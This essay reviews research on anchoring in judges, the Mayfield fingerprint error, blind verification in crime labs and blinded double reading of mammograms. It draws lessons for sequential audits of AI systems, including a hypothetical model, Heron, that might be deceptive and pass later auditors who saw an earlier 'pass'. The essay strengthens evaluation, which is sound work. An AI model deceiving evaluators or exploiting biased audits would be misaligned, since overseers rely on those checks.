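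## How far do earlier rulings and figures sway judges?

Judges often hear someone else's figure or conclusion before they form their own, and the law expects them to ignore anything irrelevant to the case. Researchers have been testing how well judges and jurors ignore such information since at least the 1980s. Most of the experiments involve numbers, such as a proposed prison term, and only a few involve an earlier conclusion about the same case, which is what a later auditor receives.

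### Numbers that should not count

In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in a hypothetical criminal case, and then chose a sentence. They knew the demand was random, but still gave longer sentences when it was high. In a related experiment, a journalist who telephoned during a break supplied the number. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists three experiments from the 2006 paper, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. In each, sentences in the high and low groups differed by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how much sentences vary from person to person.

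Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2000) tested whether a figure in an early ruling sways a judge's later award in the same case. US federal courts hear certain lawsuits only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Some of the federal judges in the study first ruled on a motion to dismiss a personal injury suit for falling short of that sum. The injuries were so serious that the motion was frivolous, and it was no evidence of what they were worth. These judges awarded 29% less than judges who had not ruled on the motion, according to *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by the same researchers. The study had 116 participants, and the effect was about 0.4 standard deviations.

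The researchers then tested other numbers, and all of them influenced judges. Settlement offers affected awards even after the researchers reminded the judges that such offers are inadmissible. If auditors are similar, telling them to disregard an earlier verdict won't be enough. Judges also gave a serious offender far less time if they had just sentenced a minor offender to several months.

In another test, 526 judges set a fine for a noisy bar. Half read that the bar was called "Roadhouse 58" and half that it was called "Roadhouse 11,866", after its street address. The median fine was $1,000 in the first group and $1,683 in the second, where seven judges set the fine at exactly $11,866. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weaker evidence than the $75,000 study, where the gap was also easier to interpret.

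### How strong is the pull?

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals. Some studies compared people who saw a figure with people who saw none, and others compared a high figure with a low one. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Group of results | A figure against no figure | A high figure against a low one |
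|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant figures | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Figures from one side in the dispute | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant figures | 0.59 | 0.65 (two results) |

If awards followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 would mean that about 72% of people who saw a high figure awarded more than the average person who saw none. With no effect, the share would be 50%.

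The corrected row allows for publication bias, the tendency of weak or null results to stay unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated that 14 such results were missing for each type of study, and recalculated the average with them included. The effect remained well above zero. They warn, however, that these correction methods work poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it seems to here, so the corrected figures are also uncertain.

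Legal professionals moved slightly less than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance. Relevance also made surprisingly little difference, though it would be sensible to give some weight to a relevant figure, such as an award in a similar case, and none to an irrelevant one. Collins's defence of people who follow good advice therefore can't explain these results. Very high figures may have had less influence than moderate ones, although only five comparisons with a control group tested them. If that pattern is real, it is a problem for auditing, because a competent team's verdict will usually be plausible and so may sway later auditors more than an extreme one would.

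Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that many of these experiments are artificial. Real judges rarely take calls from journalists about a sentence. Many experimenters also asked participants whether the figure was too high or too low before asking for a sentence, which no court does. In one earlier study, the effect disappeared without that question. The meta-analysis gives the second objection only limited support. In studies with a control group, the effect was the same with or without the question. In studies without a control group, the effect was smaller when the question was left out, but not reliably.

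Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a more realistic experiment and published their analysis plan in advance. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with police and witness reports, the relevant law and closing speeches from both sides. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence proposed either 6 years and 3 months or 2 years and 3 months. Both sides' figures influenced the sentences, but the order of the speeches did not. The data best fitted a pattern in which some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. A moderate average effect among auditors could therefore mean that most of them ignore an earlier verdict and a few adopt it outright.

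Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that following the two sides' demands might be a rational use of information. Evidence from real courts has the same problem. They cite a study of a California felony court, where a probation officer's recommendation, the first information the judge received, strongly influenced the sentence. The recommendation resembles an earlier verdict more than a throw of dice does, because the officer had already assessed the offender. But a judge and a competent officer who look at the same offender should often agree anyway, just as METR and Anthropic might.

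### The prosecution's file

German criminal judges lead the questioning of witnesses, and they read the investigation file before the trial begins. The legal scholar Bernd Schünemann tested in simulated trials what this does to their decisions. Judges who had read the file beforehand convicted more often than judges who had not, as Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008) report in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*

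*O juiz penal e a teoria da dissonância cognitiva*, an article in Portuguese, quotes Schünemann's conclusions about how this happens. He concluded that judges find it harder to notice and remember evidence that conflicts with the file than evidence that fits it. He also thought they use their questions to confirm their initial hypothesis rather than to learn more. Using questions this way would be especially harmful in red-teaming, where auditors choose their own tests and may never see the evidence a different test would have produced.

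The higher conviction rate does not prove bias, because the file contains evidence as well as the prosecution's view of it, and some of the additional convictions may have been correct. In the terms of the Heron example, judges who read the file received the raw evidence, the findings and the verdict together. An experimenter could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the prosecution's assessment by giving a third group the same evidence without the assessment. Poorer memory for conflicting evidence is harder to excuse, since having more information is no reason to overlook part of it.

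Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, reviewed this work together with American experiments, including some on witnesses discredited by cross-examination. They favoured a judge who takes an active role in the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither Germany nor the United States works this way, because German judges have read the file and American judges leave most of the questioning to the lawyers. The equivalent in AI auditing would be a team that designs its own tests before reading the developer's conclusions.

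Other experiments show that early information does not always have the most influence. Kuhn and colleagues sent all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland a film of a fictitious trial, varying the order of its three witnesses, and 208 judges replied. One defence witness helped the defendant more when judges heard that witness later, but the position of the other two made no reliable difference. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that later evidence carries more weight, but one significant result among three tests is weak support. If order had no effect, three independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time.

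Judges can also disregard an earlier ruling. In the experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. Some received a weak precedent, an earlier decision with limited force. Law professors had predicted it would matter more than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant, but it had no detectable effect. But a precedent is a ruling on a different case, so judges may find it easier to set aside than a colleague's verdict on the case in front of them.

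### Judging the same case twice

People can also be swayed by a view they formed themselves. In a study by Holyoak and Simon (1999), participants decided a complicated hypothetical lawsuit, and their assessments of the arguments shifted to fit the verdict they reached. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) describes this study and another in which people chose blindly between two options and afterwards preferred the one they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their preferences did not change. This suggests people may defend their own decisions more than those others make for them.

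White and colleagues found that an intermediate judgment can also have the opposite effect. In earlier experiments, people saw an appealing advertisement or face followed by an unappealing one, or the reverse. When they rated the first, they rated an unappealing second one lower, and an appealing second one higher, than when they only looked at the first. The researchers found a similar effect in four experiments that used an opinion survey about organisations and had 868 participants in total. None of these participants was judging guilt, and the pairs did not build up a case for one conclusion, so the result can't show which way a judge would move. It does suggest that asking auditors to record a judgment partway through an audit could change their later conclusions.

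Judges sometimes have to make an intermediate judgment about a case. A preliminary injunction is an order that a court makes before deciding a lawsuit, for example to stop a company from disclosing a disputed trade secret. To rule on one, the judge usually has to estimate who will win, and may later have to decide who has won. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that this commits judges to their first view. People who revisit a decision tend to stick to it, especially if it has already led to losses that can't be recovered. If a judge refuses an injunction and the plaintiff suffers irreparable harm, the judge has a strong motive to keep believing that the plaintiff's case was weak, even if new evidence suggests otherwise.

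Lynch proposes making the early judgment less definite. The judge would weigh the harms on each side and ask only whether the plaintiff has raised "serious questions", without predicting a winner.

Lynch infers this danger from psychological and economic research on other kinds of decisions, so the argument does not establish how often lock-in changes the result of a real lawsuit. A study could test for lock-in by comparing judges who ruled at both stages with judges who took over similar cases after a colleague had ruled on the injunction. If the original judges stuck to the early view more often, and their final decisions fared worse on appeal, that would be good evidence of lock-in. Counting how often judges confirm their first view would not be enough, because that view may have been right.

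Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, also expects judges to favour their initial view, particularly once they have announced it to the parties. Bray gives reasons for this bias but doesn't estimate its size. Bray then discusses three possible purposes of an early ruling. It can preserve options, as in the trade secret case, because a court can't make a secret confidential again once someone has disclosed it. It can also preview the judge's thinking, which may lead the parties to settle. It can also bring the decision forward, but Bray thinks courts have other tools for that.

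A judge who wants to preserve options mainly needs to know what harm would follow from acting or waiting. Who is likely to win matters less, and Bray would use that question chiefly to reject cases that raise no serious issue. Bray also wants more injunctions to expire after a set time and courts to name milestones at which new information might change the order.

Evaluators could apply the same reasoning to quick checks. If a check is meant to decide whether a release should wait, they could report only whether they found a reason to wait, rather than announce "low risk of deception" after two days of testing. A narrower verdict would commit the first team to less and leave fewer conclusions for the next team to follow.

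Lock-in is a particular concern when the same auditors return to a company, as METR has done with Anthropic, because shielding can't make them forget their earlier conclusions. A company that wanted a fresh view would have to bring in different auditors, who would need time to learn what the first team already knew.

### From the courtroom to the audit

As a rough calculation, suppose that the results for numbers apply fully to verdicts, and that half of all auditors would fail Heron if they had not seen the earlier "pass". Seeing it would move their assessments by 0.4 standard deviations, the corrected effect of seeing a figure. If their assessments follow a bell curve, only about 34% would then fail Heron, which would be a serious loss if it were deceptive.

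The true effect on auditors could be much smaller or larger. The mock jurors and judges in these experiments decided hypothetical cases alone, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Auditors work for weeks, gather their own evidence and argue with colleagues, which might weaken the influence of an earlier verdict. Among studies that compared a figure with no figure, those with longer written materials did find a slightly smaller effect than those with short ones (0.43 against 0.55). But length made almost no difference in studies that compared high figures with low ones. An earlier verdict might also sway auditors more than a throw of dice sways judges, because auditors have reputations and contracts to protect and could offend someone by disagreeing.

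The legal evidence applies most easily to audits that produce a number. Like judges turning pain into dollars, auditors have no settled scale for the risk of deception or the speed of AI research. Anthropic's private figure, for example, could have influenced METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had accelerated its work, much as a sentencing demand influences a judge.

Another difficulty is that sentences and damages in hypothetical cases have no correct answer. When a figure comes from someone who has examined the case, these experiments can therefore show that the figure changed judges' decisions but not whether it made them less accurate. Crime laboratories offer a better test, because researchers can give examiners fingerprints whose source they know.

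## Do second examiners in crime laboratories catch the first one's mistakes?

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it abroad. The FBI searched databases of prints from more than 47 million people, and the computer listed up to 20 close candidates from each database. The fourth name on one list was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Two of his colleagues agreed, as did an expert whom a court later appointed. All four were wrong, and Mayfield spent two weeks in jail.

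### What each verifier knew

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. In the Brandon Mayfield case, this was John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract. He knew that the first examiner, Green, had already declared a match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, so his check does not seem to have been hasty. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, had already looked at the prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He later reviewed Green's and Massey's reported findings, without repeating the examination, and concurred. Wieners told the Inspector General's investigators that knowing their conclusions had biased him, because he thought highly of both.

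Two other examiners looked at the prints informally, not as verifiers. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time available. The other noticed several differences, including an area at the upper left that did not fit Mayfield's finger, but gave the prints back to Green and at most mentioned the problem in passing. The FBI later told a court that the match was a "100% identification".

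On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints with a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why the result was negative, the FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners then flew to Madrid and offered an explanation for each difference. He said, for example, that the upper left area was the mark of a separate touch. The Spanish laboratory agreed to look again and put three teams on it. On 19 May it told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. On the same day the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, confirmed the FBI's match to Mayfield.

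The Spanish examiners were not blind either. They knew the FBI's conclusion, and Green had prepared enlargements for them that marked 15 points in common. But they worked for a different organisation and did not use the tiniest details, such as pores and ridge edges, which the FBI had partly relied on. They also found a better candidate. In this case, a different employer and a different method were enough to expose the error without blinding.

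A panel of outside fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought that Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. But in the report's chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the Inspector General did not find sufficient evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. The Inspector General put more weight on the similarity of the prints, because as many as ten features roughly fitted both men's fingers, and also thought it significant that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to protect, had made the same mistake.

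Moses's mistake is weaker evidence than that. The court had asked for a review of the FBI's identification, so Moses, though independent of the FBI, knew its verdict. After finding eight shared points, Moses recalled, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The prints were alike, so a blind examiner might have made the same mistake, and the case doesn't show whether knowing the verdict caused it.

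The Inspector General found signs that verification was weak at catching mistakes. FBI examiners said that verifiers hardly ever refused to confirm a match. Wieners had not had to resolve a single such dispute since becoming chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The low rate of disagreement could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers were missing mistakes.

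### Experiments with earlier conclusions

Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged in real cases years before, some now with a misleading story, such as that the suspect had confessed. The experts changed 17% of their earlier judgments, but that is only a handful of decisions, and some would probably have changed without the story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, without any story and without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners still changed about 10% of their matches and exclusions, mostly to "inconclusive".

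A confession also differs from a colleague's verdict. In another 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron told five examiners that a pair of prints was the FBI's Mayfield error. In fact, each examiner was looking at a pair they had previously declared a match, and four of the five no longer called it one. The misleading information here was a false report of an error, and the sample was again tiny. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites this result alongside a review that counted 29 studies of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines.

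In the experiment closest to a real verification, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, divided fingerprint experts into three groups. One group received no earlier conclusions, one received them in a brief report, and one received them from an internationally known expert who said the case was his own. The experts who had seen earlier conclusions made fewer errors than those who had not, but they also gave fewer definite answers of any kind. Laypeople in a similar experiment, however, tended to follow wrong suggestions.

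So experts shown a wrong verdict don't always repeat the mistake, and may answer "inconclusive" instead. That is safer than endorsing a false match, but it doesn't catch the error. Experts who know researchers are watching may also distrust a conclusion they would accept at work.

Evidence from ordinary casework points the other way. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons by Mattijssen and colleagues. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in one case in ten, for instance, blind ones would disagree in more than one in three. The gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status, which is hard to explain unless the second examiners were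 deferring. But these were real cases in which nobody knew the correct answer, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiner.

In a 2023 proficiency test, none of the bullets in question came from the gun that examiners had to consider, yet 22% of examiners declared at least one match. One of them reported that a colleague who knew the conclusion had verified it and agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright call such verification "worse than ineffective" because it looks like independent confirmation when it isn't. They are right about the misleading appearance, which is another instance of the criminalist's paradox. Their further claim that informed verification reinforces errors has much less support, mainly this anecdote and a field study that could not measure accuracy.

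### How many mistakes would a blind examiner catch?

Ulery and colleagues could estimate how often fingerprint examiners made mistakes because they knew where every print came from. In their first test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger, and wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different fingers.

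The researchers estimated that a blind second examiner would agree with 19% of the false exclusions. If examiners' mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be about 8%, so the correlation between their misses (ρ in the earlier formula) is only about 0.1. Even the examiners who had made the false exclusions repeated only 30% of them seven months later. Many of these errors therefore seem to be lapses or close calls, which a fresh look has a good chance of catching.

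In the test by Ulery and colleagues, no two examiners declared the same false match, whereas four did in the Mayfield case. The Mayfield prints may have been exceptionally confusing, the verdict may have spread from one examiner to the next, or both. The test included difficult pairs that the FBI's computer had picked out as similar, but false matches were so rare that it provides little evidence about the worst cases. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* adds that examiners in such studies know they are being tested, and that the prints tend to be of higher quality than those from crime scenes. Ulery and colleagues also had no group that saw the first examiner's answer, so their estimate suggests how much an independent check can catch, but not how much of that benefit is lost when the verifier knows the verdict.

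### Sequential unmasking

Verification was one weak point in the Mayfield case. Another was that, after seeing Mayfield's print, the FBI examiners began to find features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. Five of the features that Green marked had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the Inspector General found no evidence that Green had noticed them before looking at Mayfield's print.

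Sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this kind of backward reasoning. A group of scientists and lawyers led by Dan Krane proposed it in 2008 for DNA analysis, where an ambiguous sample can look clearer once the analyst knows which profile to expect. The examiner works in a fixed order:

1. Examine the evidence from the crime scene alone, and write down what it shows.
2. Look at the suspect's sample as late as possible, and only when the comparison requires it.
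3. Compare the two, and document any change to the original interpretation.

The third step allows unlimited changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015), written with several of the original proposers, objects that documenting a change does not stop bias from causing it. But it does not call for forbidding all changes, because the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order and also has the examiner record how certain each judgment is before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can use a score, a phrase or a colour, such as green for certain and red for questionable.

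They suggest several ways to limit changes to an examiner's initial judgments. A laboratory could cap the share of judgments that an examiner may change, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgments fairly easily, but prohibit changes to confident ones or require a blind review by someone else. If many of the initial judgments are tentative, several examiners could interpret the evidence separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

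The FBI now requires its fingerprint examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at a known print, according to the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). If they later rely on a feature they had not marked, they must mark it on a second photograph so that the original record stays unchanged.

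Dror and Kukucka expanded the method in 2021 to cover any information an expert might receive. They rank each item by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance to the task, and the expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a forensic pathologist would examine the body before reading anything else about the death. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned the method into a worksheet. The user names the item and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it could do. Another examiner's verdict would presumably rate high on bias and low on relevance, so the expert would see it last or not at all.

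There is little evidence that the order alone makes experts more accurate, though the logic is persuasive. *Bias is persistent* notes that scholars recommend sequencing despite a lack of empirical studies. It also describes a preregistered experiment on assessing criminals' risk of reoffending, in which irrelevant information still biased the assessments when people received the case information in the recommended order. That task involves no physical trace to interpret first, so the method may work better for fingerprints. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research, says it is unclear how investigators could apply the expanded version at a scene.

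### Case managers and blind re-examination

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) compares sequential unmasking with two alternatives. A laboratory can appoint a case manager, who knows the whole case and gives examiners only the information their task requires. Or it can let the first examiner know everything and have a second one, who has seen none of the biasing details, repeat the key judgments.

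A case manager works well for withholding information that an examiner never needs, such as a confession, and can also withhold a colleague's verdict. But an examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprint to compare it, so the fingerprint requires sequential unmasking instead. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) recommends using different people at each stage and passing on only what the next stage needs. This gives the person who selects the information a lot of power, because the examiner may not notice a mistaken omission.

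Blind re-examination is the closest of these methods to a second audit. It lets the first examiner use the full context but doesn't protect that examiner from bias. If the two examiners disagree, that points to a possible error. The method requires a second complete examination. Verifiers can also receive an evidence line-up, in which the suspect's print appears among prints from people known to be innocent. Experiments reported in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* suggest that using line-ups only at the verification stage would still reduce incorrect matches.

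### What examiners object to

Many examiners do not think they need such protection. In *Cognitive bias and blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners from 21 countries. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many accepted that bias affected other examiners but not themselves. Willpower does little to reduce bias if people can't tell what has influenced them. Examiners also have more practical objections to blind testing.

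One worry about shielding examiners is that they may lose information that matters. Dror and colleagues concede that relevance is sometimes hard to judge in advance. Some evidence also includes context that is hard to hide. A handwriting expert can hardly avoid reading the letter, and a bloodstain pattern may reveal the type of crime. Workload is another problem. The FBI considered adding decoy prints to its blind verifications so that verifiers could not assume every case contained a match. Staff found realistic decoys difficult and time-consuming to create, and the laboratory dropped the idea.

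Some examiners also object that context makes their decisions more accurate, but this objection faces the criminalist's paradox. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises Thompson's later modelling of the effect on verdicts, which found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare matches on weaker evidence.

### Laboratories that adopted blind verification

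After the Mayfield case, the FBI kept ordinary verification and added blind verification where it thought mistakes were most likely, mainly in cases that rest on a single print. A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team and gives them unmarked photographs, without the computer's list of candidates. The policy covers single exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches, partly so that verifiers can't infer the first examiner's conclusion from being asked to check it. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess that conclusion.

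The FBI also had examiners blindly repeat 174 old identifications, each based on a single print from a computer search, and they confirmed all of them. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the re-examination caught every error, an error rate of 1.7% would produce a clean result about one time in twenty. By 2011 all the examiners the Inspector General interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements with a verifier, and they said they felt free to disagree. The laboratory had changed several other things at the same time, including its training and documentation, so we can't credit blinding alone.

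The Inspector General feared that when two examiners disagreed, one might be "talked into" agreeing with the other, and recommended sending disputes to new examiners. The FBI still asks the original two to discuss their differences first, but a blind verifier must now check any identification that results from a dispute.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind verification of firearms comparisons in November 2015. The second examiner doesn't see the first one's notes or conclusions, and the two discuss their results only after a manager has recorded both. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports 40 such verifications. Eight led the examiners to consult each other, and none ended in an unresolved conflict. That rate of one in five is much higher than the old FBI unit's, which apparently had no refusals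 to verify in thousands of verifications. However, a consultation is milder than a refusal, and comparing bullets is different from comparing fingerprints.

Houston has also made convincing decoys, which the FBI found difficult. Between 2015 and 2018 its quality staff submitted 973 fake cases across six disciplines, disguised as ordinary police work. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as fakes. A laboratory with such a programme could send the same decoys to blind and informed verifiers and, because its staff know the expected answers, count the errors each group catches. This would measure accuracy, which the European field study did not do.

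## What happens in medicine when the second reader does not know the first result?

Crime laboratories seldom learn whether a match in a real case was correct. Breast screening programmes get better feedback, because women with suspicious X-rays have further tests and many missed cancers are found within a few years. England and the Netherlands have also used both shielded and unshielded second readers in routine work, so researchers can compare the accuracy of the two approaches as well as how often the first and second readers agree.

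### Double reading, recall and arbitration

In much of Europe, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Each reader either clears the woman until the next round of screening or recommends a recall, which brings her back for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalls are false alarms, and in England only about one in five leads to a cancer diagnosis.

If the two readers disagree, the programme needs a rule to settle it. English centres use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, an English guide for screening services, treats arbitration as a different skill from reading mammograms, and one that comes with experience. The Dutch programme described below had no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall.

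Arbitration can correct a mistake only if the readers disagree. Suppose the first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. A blinded second reader clears her, and the arbiter looks at the images and sends her home. An unblinded second reader might go along with the recall despite having doubts. The arbiter then never sees the images, and the woman has tests she did not need. An auditor who copies an earlier evaluator's false alarm could likewise prevent a third opinion that would have corrected it.

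### A million women in England

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women who attended 43 English centres between late 2012 and late 2014. Second readers could normally see the first reader's opinion at 23 centres but not at 14, and the other six mixed the two practices. When blinding was on, the software showed only "Entered" in place of the opinion.

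Second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they could see it. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, unblinded second readers also recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for blinded readers. Across all screenings, unblinded second readers disagreed with 33.0% of the first reader's recalls, and blinded readers disagreed with 38.6%. If the unblinded readers had disagreed as often as the blinded ones, they would have disputed about 2,200 more recalls.

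Seeing an all-clear made no such difference. Among women at their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see the all-clear. Perhaps all-clears are too common to sway second readers, since first readers clear about 95% of women. A "pass" for an AI system might influence later auditors more.

| Outcome | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
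|---|---|---|
| Women the first reader recalled | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Women the second reader recalled | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer found at screening | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalls that were cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Cooper and colleagues then adjusted for age, earlier screening, and differences between readers and centres. For a 60-year-old at her first screening, blinding was associated with lower odds of recall (an odds ratio of 0.923, where 1 would mean no difference). The 95% credible interval was 0.864 to 0.986, meaning that under the model the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The reduction was larger for women of that age who had attended before (an odds ratio of 0.871).

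The odds ratio for finding a cancer with blinding was 1.029, with an interval from 0.970 to 1.089, which is consistent with anything from slightly fewer cancers found to about 9% more. Blinded and unblinded reading each caught about 82% of cancers, counting those that appeared in the three years after screening. The benefit of blinding was therefore fewer recalls of healthy women, by roughly 200 per 100,000 women screened.

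However, blinding may not explain the whole gap between second readers. The table's first row shows that first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. Their gap was 0.26 percentage points, more than half of the 0.45-point gap between second readers. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different women. First readers may also decide differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion. Centres were not randomly assigned to blinding, so adjustment can remove only the differences the researchers measured.

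The odds ratio for recall was similar (0.883) among the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres. Differences between centres are therefore a less likely explanation, but readers at the mixed centres could switch blinding on or off themselves.

The evidence that unblinded second readers copy the first result is stronger than the evidence that blinding improves outcomes. Second readers at unblinded centres did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, as would be expected if they were simply quicker to recall. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding wherever a programme uses arbitration. European guidelines once recommended it too, but the latest version Cooper and colleagues cite makes no recommendation outside research.

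### Alternate months in the Netherlands

A Dutch team had a better way to isolate the effect of blinding. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared 44,491 blinded screenings with 42,996 unblinded ones in a screening region that switched between the two methods every month from July 2009 to July 2011. This was not a randomised trial, but women who attend in one month should be much like those who attend in the next.

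Blinded reading caught 83% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, compared with 76% for unblinded reading, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Screening found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women with blinded reading and 6.5 with unblinded reading, a difference that chance could more easily produce (p = 0.14). Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3%. Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimated that blinding would lead to 0.9 more cancers found and 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. They thought the extra cancers found justified the extra recalls. The region had replaced unblinded reading by 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*.

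*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed a later series of 99,013 screenings in the south of the Netherlands. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers; the other 530 recalls were false alarms.

Some of the 82 cancers might never have caused harm. Most were small or had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and the invasive ones were more often slow-growing types than the invasive cancers the first readers found. Coolen and colleagues compared two readers with one, so their figures do not show how many of the 82 an unblinded second reader would have missed.

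Blinded second readers still missed many of the cancers that the first readers missed. In the two years after screening, 162 more cancers appeared, though some may not have been visible earlier. If all of them count as misses, the second readers caught only about a third of the cancers the first readers had missed. The radiographers who took the X-rays also noted whether they would recall each woman. A supervising radiologist reviewed the women whom only the radiographer had flagged and recalled 22, six of whom had cancer. The radiologists could see the radiographers' opinions all along, so even the "blinded" second readers knew the radiographer's verdict, though not the first radiologist's.

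### Why blinding cut recalls in one country and raised them in the other

Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for disagreements. A Dutch second reader could add a recall but not cancel one, so more disagreement meant more recalls. In England, an arbiter could cancel a recall if the second reader disagreed with it. An English study led by Taylor-Phillips found that, of 7,055 cancers, 627 (8.9%) were detected only by the second reader, and that double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls than single reading would have. The review *Double reading in breast cancer screening* separates studies by blinding and by how programmes combine the two decisions, because the value of a second reader depends on both.

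Cooper and colleagues summarise a follow-up study in which the same Dutch team examined what arbitration would have done in their region. A third radiologist reviewed the disputed cases and decided which women to recall. Disagreements made up 57% of recalls with blinding and 29% without, so blinding gave the third radiologist far more disputed cases to review.

| Procedure | Women recalled | Recalls that were cancer | Cancers caught |
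|---|---|---|---|
| Not blinded, every disagreement recalled | 2.8% | 23% | 76% |
| Not blinded, with arbitration | 2.3% | 28% | 73% |
| Blinded, every disagreement recalled | 3.4% | 22% | 83% |
| Blinded, with arbitration | 2.2% | 31% | 76% |

Blinding with arbitration would have caught the same share of cancers as the old method, which used neither, while recalling about a fifth fewer women. Blinding alone would have caught more cancers but recalled more women. The programme could have used the extra disagreements either to find more cancers or to recall fewer healthy women. However, the third radiologist's decisions affected no patients, and might have been more cautious if they had.

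When only one evaluator fails a system, a company could likewise either stop the release or send the case to a third team. Stopping every such release will catch more dangerous systems but also delay more safe ones. Arbitration should cause fewer delays, but the third team will sometimes dismiss a real danger, as the Dutch arbiter dismissed some real cancers.

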